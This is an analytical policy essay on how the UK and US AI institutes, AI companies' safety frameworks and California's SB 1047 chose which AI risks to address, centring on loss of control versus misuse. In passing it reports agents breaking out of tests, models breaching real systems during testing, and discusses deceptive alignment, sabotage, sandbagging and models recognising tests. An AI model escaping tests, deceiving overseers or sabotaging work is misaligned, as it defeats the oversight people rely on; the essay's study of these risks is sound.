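On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

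Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, but he had now taken bias off its agenda, and its researchers had published a study of biased career advice a year earlier. In that study, a model told a teenager with rich parents and an interest in French and history to become a diplomat 93% of the time. It gave a similar teenager with poorer parents the same advice 13% of the time.

The announcement doesn't mention loss of control either. But ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. He added that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes.

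The AI Security Institute kept that work. Its report on trends at the frontier gives results for chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, and for "autonomy skills", which include simplified versions of AI research and self-replication. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The institute's website lists alignment, autonomy and control among its research areas, as well as cyber misuse and safeguards. By control, it means overseeing systems that may be somewhat misaligned.

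Kyle dropped the present harms and kept loss of control, as critics of the 2023 warnings might have predicted. He was making room for crime and national security, and he gave public expectations as a reason for the change. Nothing in the announcement suggests that he dropped bias because of fears of extinction, so it doesn't support the critics' argument that such fears distract from present harms.

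### The American institute

The United States created its AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to carry out the Commerce Department's duties under Biden's order, as Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) reported. Its initial scope was therefore broad. The goals in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, released in May 2024, did not rank the threats and were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other institutions.

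Her successor, Howard Lutnick, was more selective. On 3 June 2025 he turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It was also to look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

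The list leaves out loss of human control, deception and self-replication. "Such as" means that CAISI could still study them, but "demonstrable" favours risks that tests can already show, which brings the earlier scoring problem close to being a rule. OpenAI later described similar work with the British institute, including testing safeguards against biological misuse and looking for security flaws in products.

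Trump's order on frontier models, signed in June 2026, was narrower still. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, which the government would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to those models 30 days before a planned release. Biden's definition had included weapons, hacking and evasion of control, while the new one depended on hacking. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not check how the testing would work.

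Loss of control returned to the agenda in October, after several companies' agents broke out of tests over the summer. By then CAISI had been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, so the new name does not mean the centre deals only with systems that outperform all humans.

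CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for what CAISSI calls an "SI control incident". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term applies only when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, its actions count as instructed, so the episode is not primarily a control incident. The AI is the source of a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target.

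This separates misuse from loss of control much more carefully than anyone had in 2023. It also avoids the problem of intentions, since an investigator doesn't need to know why an agent took an action to establish that nobody ordered it. The summer's incidents may not fully explain the change. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies' document builds on a NIST workshop in May and on a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI plan.

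The centre has few resources to pursue a wider scope. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press investigation, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. One director lasted a few days in April 2026 and the next a few months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), this arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

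### The signatories' part, and the experts' list

Some of the 2023 signatories helped shape the British work. Bengio, who had signed both warnings, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirms that the board stayed on. Krueger advised the taskforce on its research plans. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, who had urged companies in an April 2023 essay to slow the race to "God-like AI", remained in charge. At the renaming, Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. The renaming announcement also quoted Amodei, who spoke mostly about using AI in public services and promised to keep working with the institute.

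Bengio had the most influence over the experts' list of risks. The Bletchley countries agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked him to chair it. The International AI Safety Report, as it became, was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Its second full edition came out in February 2026.

The 2026 edition divides the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include disruption to jobs and damage to people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Unlike the delegates at Bletchley, the report groups loss of control with much more ordinary malfunctions. According to the report, current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, but were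 improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

Experts did not agree on how likely loss of control was. The 2025 edition described some who thought it implausible, others who thought it likely, and others who thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition still reported wide disagreement. Experts also disagree about biological and cyber risks, but mostly about how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do, whereas some doubt that loss of control will happen at all.

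## Which risks did AI companies write into their frameworks?

AI companies also had to choose which risks to name, and a company that names a danger may later have to hold back its own product. In September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic published the first *frontier framework*, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, the research organisation behind the phishing test shown at the summit, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

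### How a capability threshold works

A framework connects four things:

1. a threat, such as somebody using a model to make a biological weapon;
2. a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt;
3. an evaluation, which tells the company how close a model is to the threshold;
4. a response that the company must make once a model gets there.

Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model has enough biological capability to help with dangerous weapons, Anthropic has to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

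Tests can miss abilities that a determined user would find, so a company also needs a margin for error. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and began requiring its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In May 2025 it could no longer make that case for biology, so it turned on its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

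### A biological threshold and an AI-research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has thresholds for both kinds of danger.

| | Known chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | People with modest skills cause a catastrophe | AI progress speeds up so much that many other dangers arrive very quickly |
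| **Threshold** | A model can significantly help someone with, say, a science degree to make and use such a weapon | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| **Evidence** | Tests of biological knowledge, laboratory trials | Trends in benchmark scores, forecasts |
| **Response** | Classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, protection against theft | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, published reports with outside review |

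The biological threshold describes a person and a task, so testers can recruit people with science degrees, give some of them a model, and compare how far each group gets with the task.

To apply the doubling rule for AI research, Anthropic has to compare its progress with what would have happened without AI's help. Suppose that in a normal year the company's training computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms both triple, which makes a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Two normal years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so if the company achieves that in one year, it has doubled its rate of progress. It then has to judge whether automation caused much of the gain, since more staff or more chips could also explain it, and whether the trend is likely to accelerate further.

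Anthropic admits that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". In 2023 it used a different sign of danger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had set, didn't justify stronger safeguards, and added the AI research threshold. It split that threshold in two in March 2025, merged the parts in February 2026, and revised the result in April and July. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but something else slows it down, leaving overall progress steady.

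Biological testing hasn't given clear answers either. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low. But the tests are too easy for those results to prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

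The main advantage of the biological threshold is that Anthropic knew what to do while it was unsure whether a model had reached it. It could afford the safeguards, so it added them as a precaution. It can also test whether they work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had met a goal of finding ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined.

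### What happened when a company approached the AI-research threshold

In an August 2026 report on its models' risks, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

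METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too wide to establish whether the pace of progress has doubled.

On 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true. But Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts secret, so outsiders can't check its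 reasoning.

A threshold for misaligned AI is even harder to test. Anthropic's applies to systems that a company relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of deception to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. No test produces a score for this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead presents a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The company concedes that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, which would weaken some of the evidence.

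### The Seoul commitments

Most companies wrote their frameworks after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could decide which risks to include, so the signatories agreed on a procedure without arguing about threats.

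Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by then, and their lists of threats were fairly similar. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the three and identifies four shared concerns: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and automated AI research.

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies that had accepted the commitments but had not published a framework, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

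### How the lists changed

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's framework first covered misuse, especially for weapons, and models that could survive on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic added sabotage by an AI system and divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel kinds. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations, which it had been studying without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and guessed that Anthropic now thought these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. Dropping cyber operations looks unfortunate in hindsight. That summer, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

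#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy", and graded each risk from low to critical. The 2025 version cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The research side of OpenAI's old autonomy category became the self-improvement category, and OpenAI moved much of the rest to a list of "Research Categories". These include models that copy themselves, undermine safeguards, work alone for long periods, or deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI thinks these could cause severe harm but has not finished working out how the harm would happen or how to measure it. Several of the abilities most relevant to loss of control therefore have no threshold of their own.

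The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the 2023 version covered in one sentence. But it objects that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A company could therefore develop a model with a worrying ability to improve itself without having to apply those safeguards.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was unconvinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he recalled that the company had once set the critical threshold for persuasion at a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported that other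 outsiders praised the clearer categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update, though he accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments.

The removal is surprising because manipulation was the danger Altman had described most specifically to the Senate in 2023. But it doesn't show that he had stopped worrying about it. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of a severe harm, so the company may just have decided that it didn't belong in a framework for catastrophes.

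OpenAI later put manipulation and loss of control into a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also covers cybersecurity and CBRN weapons, and explains how the company meets its legal obligations. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

#### Google DeepMind

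Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The following February, Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears obedient while pursuing other aims.

That September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company was developing tests with human participants. OpenAI and Google DeepMind thus reached opposite conclusions about whether much the same danger belonged in a framework.

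*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, divides risks into two groups. One is misuse, which covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The other combines machine-learning research and misalignment, which makes some sense because a misaligned system has its best opportunity for sabotage when a company uses AI to build its next model.

#### Meta and xAI

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and limited it to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological weapons. The company promised to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes described in the framework and Meta could not reduce the risk. The framework set no threshold for loss of control.

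xAI published a draft the same month and a fuller version in August 2025. It covered malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, xAI used a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure, and said it would deploy a system only if the system lied less than half the time. This is easy to test, but it's a strange threshold. A model that lies 40% of the time would pass, and the score reveals little about whether people could shut the model down.

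### Is loss of control tied to a response?

The table compares the versions described above. It includes automated AI research because companies treat this as a route to loss of control, although a company could speed up research without losing control.

| Framework | Is loss of control named? | Does it have a threshold? | What response follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, July 2026 | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research is separate | Yes for both, though neither has a simple test | Published risk analysis for sabotage; security, record-keeping and alignment work for automated research |
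| **OpenAI**, April 2025 | Partly, through self-improvement and several research categories | Only for self-improvement | Safeguards for self-improvement; the research categories trigger none |
| **Google DeepMind**, April 2026 | Yes, as misalignment | Yes: a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, and "critical" levels for AI research | Security measures and limits on deployment |
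| **Meta**, February 2025 | No | No | None |
| **xAI**, August 2025 | Yes | Yes, a score on a test of honesty | xAI deploys only systems that meet the required score |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a tracked level for each of two abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers, stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. As with Biden's executive order, the threshold measures a model's abilities rather than its intentions.

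### Did the signatories' companies choose differently from Meta?

In early 2025, the differences between the frameworks matched what the companies' leaders had signed in 2023. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement, and all three companies' frameworks covered at least part of the risk of losing control of AI. xAI's framework included this risk too. Its founder, Musk, had signed the pause letter, and its adviser Dan Hendrycks had organised the extinction statement. None of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement, and Meta's framework left out loss of control.

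Five companies are too few to show that beliefs caused the difference. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, so some of the similarity may come from imitation. Meta also had a business reason to focus on misuse. It released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so it had little control over who used them or for what.

The difference also shrank. Meta was assessing loss of control under an updated framework by April 2026, when it released its Muse Spark model. OpenAI had meanwhile moved several related risks to its research list, even though Altman had signed the extinction statement. A leader's signature was therefore a reasonable guide to the risks in a company's first framework, but a poor guide to which of them the company kept.

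Biological weapons, a danger that comes from people outside the companies, were the only specific danger that all five companies covered. The companies differed on nuclear weapons, even though the extinction statement names them. Google DeepMind included them, OpenAI put them on its research list, and Anthropic removed them.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, so it would have to stop if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

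Anthropic's 2023 framework allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover a rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old pledge was therefore conditional from the start, though many people evidently didn't read it that way.

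Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company might not reduce the danger. If it paused while rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Hassabis had objected to the pause letter on similar grounds.

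Anthropic also said that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade governments and rivals that a threshold mattered, and that Washington had become less interested in regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards, it added, were more than any one company could achieve alone. It cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible".

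Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that a company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could force a pause.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by state hackers, for example, is now only a recommendation. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals, grade itself on them, and publish a risk report every three to six months. It also kept its existing safeguards.

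Anthropic's policy also still includes a conditional promise to delay. Anthropic must delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them or delay. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances, but does not require it to.

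In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting the change in advance. But he thought it had broken promises people had relied on, and that companies and governments would now find it harder to trust one another. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, recalled Anthropic employees saying he should hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment.

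Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and wrote that post, answered this kind of complaint in advance. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. His defence rests on what the policy said, while the critics object to what the company let people believe. The critics have the stronger argument, since Anthropic benefited from its reputation for binding itself and, as Williams and Freund observe, did not correct the impression.

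Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They still worried that the company had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that rivals would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

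The dispute was over what a company should do about the danger. When Anthropic rewrote its framework, it described the threat more precisely, giving sabotage by AI systems its own category, but promised less about how it would respond. It did not claim that loss of control had become less likely.

The November announcement was the first test of the new arrangement for AI research. The old policy would have required Anthropic to have matching safeguards or stop, unless it used its exception. The new one required it to pursue its security and alignment plans, and to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models above the threshold. The milder consequences may have made the announcement easier, as Williams and Freund's argument would predict, although a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en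 del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, was by then attacking Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

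## Did California's SB 1047 split the signatories?

A law is harder for a company to escape than its own framework, which it can rewrite, as Anthropic did. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have turned many of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement the year before, was one of the bill's three co-sponsors, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. Both houses passed the bill in late August by about three to one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

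### The models and harms it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations if the computing cost more than $100 million. Biden's executive order used the same computation threshold but had no cost condition. The bill also covers a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and costs more than $10 million.

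A developer's duties depended on the risk of a "critical harm", which a model had to cause or "materially enable". The bill lists four kinds:

1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon;
2. mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
3. the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence;
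4. other grave harms to public safety that are about as severe.

A harm did not count if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from other software that the model had contributed little to.

The weapons and cyberattack clauses are mainly about misuse. The clause on autonomous conduct comes closest to covering loss of control. It handles intent by comparing the model with a person, so the state would not have to prove that the model wanted anything, although a court would still have to decide what state of mind to imagine that person having. The clause also covers an agent that a criminal deliberately releases, so it doesn't separate misuse from misalignment. It mentions neither extinction nor deception.

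The bill addressed loss of control more clearly in the duties it set for developers. It would have required them to be able to shut down every model they controlled. They would also have had to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, including a model acting "other than at the request of a user", if the incident had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. When testing a model, they would have had to consider whether it could help create another dangerous one.

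### Duties and liability

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and publish a safety and security protocol, much like a frontier framework. Before releasing it, the developer had to test it, add safeguards, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill banned release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Employees could take safety concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were.

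Companies would not need a licence and could write their own protocols. The attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or was an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages or order a company to stop.

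To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, the court would look at how good its protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company could write a weak protocol, but it would then find it harder to defend itself in court if something went wrong.

### How the amendments changed it

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, complained in May that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before they started training. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version that would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required annual certification. The Markup (2024) reported that legislators widened whistleblower protections in June.

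Anthropic had the most visible influence on the final version of the bill. In a letter of 23 July, it said it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). The company argued that nobody yet knew how best to prevent a catastrophe, so the state might enforce the wrong methods. It wanted the law to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
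|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm has occurred | Partly met: the largest fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, though the bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Met |
| Remove identity checks on customers of computing clusters | Not met |
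| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not met: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not met in full: they still covered contractors and reports of dangerous models |
| Remove the catch-all fourth harm | Not met |

The standard of care changed too. Under the earlier text, a company's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The final text required reasonable care, which is easier to show when the science is unsettled. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

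### Where the signatories stood

| Signatory | Signed in 2023 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Both warnings | For |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction statement | For |
| Elon Musk | Pause letter | For |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Extinction statement | Company against the July version; Amodei wrote in August that the benefits likely outweighed the costs |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Extinction statement | Company against |
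| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Extinction statement | Parent company Google critical |
| Ted Lieu (US House of Representatives) | Extinction statement | No known public position |

Bengio and Russell had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, which Hinton had thought hopeless. All three now agreed on SB 1047, a much weaker measure. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable (liable regardless of fault) for a catastrophe.

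The professors put misuse first, warning of attacks on infrastructure and dangerous weapons, and wrote that autonomous agents would make the danger worse. They did not mention extinction. They told investors who called the risks science fiction that, if so, companies should not object to being accountable for them. This reply is incomplete because a company would have to pay for tests and audits even if the danger never appeared.

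Musk was less emphatic. In a post reproduced by iSideWith, he wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill and compared AI with any other technology that could endanger the public. He named no particular threat, but he was supporting rules that could cost him money, because he owned xAI, which was building large models.

In its July letter, Anthropic named both misuse and AI systems that "act autonomously in destructive ways". It argued that a developer should share responsibility for somebody else's attack because a developer can train a model to refuse to help, whereas a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack. Anthropic also thought liability would appeal to people who doubted the risks, because they could decline to take precautions and bear the consequences if they were wrong.

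Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August, after the amendments, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). His specific warnings were about misuse, which he thought could become serious within one to three years, and he no longer mentioned autonomous AI. He did not ask Newsom to sign. *Astral Codex Ten* counts the company as a supporter, which slightly overstates its position. When Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next bill a year later, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

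OpenAI sent its letter to Wiener on the same day. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It left issues such as deepfakes and hiring bias to the states. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

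Altman had asked the US Senate to license AI developers in 2023, so OpenAI did not plainly reverse itself by asking for federal rules instead of SB 1047. But the federal law it preferred did not exist. The federal measures Kwon praised were Biden's order, voluntary commitments, and bills to support the US AI Safety Institute, research and education. As he described them, none would make a developer liable for a catastrophe.

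Two former OpenAI employees made a similar complaint in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems responsibly. They alleged that the company had made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions. They also argued that Congress could override California's law by passing its own, which is a good reply to the worry about a patchwork of state laws.

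Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, objected in a letter that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks and harms. A policy executive's letter is weak evidence of what Hassabis thought. Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

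Lieu, a California Democrat, co-chaired the House task force on AI. Eight other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Lieu is not listed among them, but this doesn't show that he supported the bill. In December 2025 he said he did not oppose Congress overriding state AI laws if it first set a reasonable standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

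### Employees who contradicted their employers

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies asked him to sign it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number at around 120, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put it at 113. Hinton signed as a former Google employee. Other signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and xAI's head of legal.

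Thirty-seven of them were still working for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They account for about a third of the signatures but a very small share of the companies' staff, too few to show what most employees thought. Their signatures do show that a company's position can't be taken as its employees' views.

In September, the employees warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and lead to cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, Axios reported. They thought companies could reasonably test for such harms. Three months earlier, another group of current and former employees had published a letter warning of a much wider range of dangers, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection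 (2024) quoted that letter at the top of its analysis of the bill. The September group may have feared the same things, but they based their argument on the dangers that matched the bill's first two clauses.

### What the other opponents disputed

Some opponents outside the 2023 coalitions did reject the threat. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She wanted legislators to deal with misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She also objected that nobody had yet developed the standard tests a company would need to check whether its model could cause a critical harm.

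Lofgren relied partly on people who had criticised the pause letter. She cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for her claim that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In their later letter, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that Emily Bender's testimony to Congress contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. The 2023 dispute between critics and signatories had become part of the case against the bill. Lofgren was partly right about the tests, since the companies themselves had trouble with their thresholds. But a lack of past disasters is poor evidence about models more capable than any that existed.

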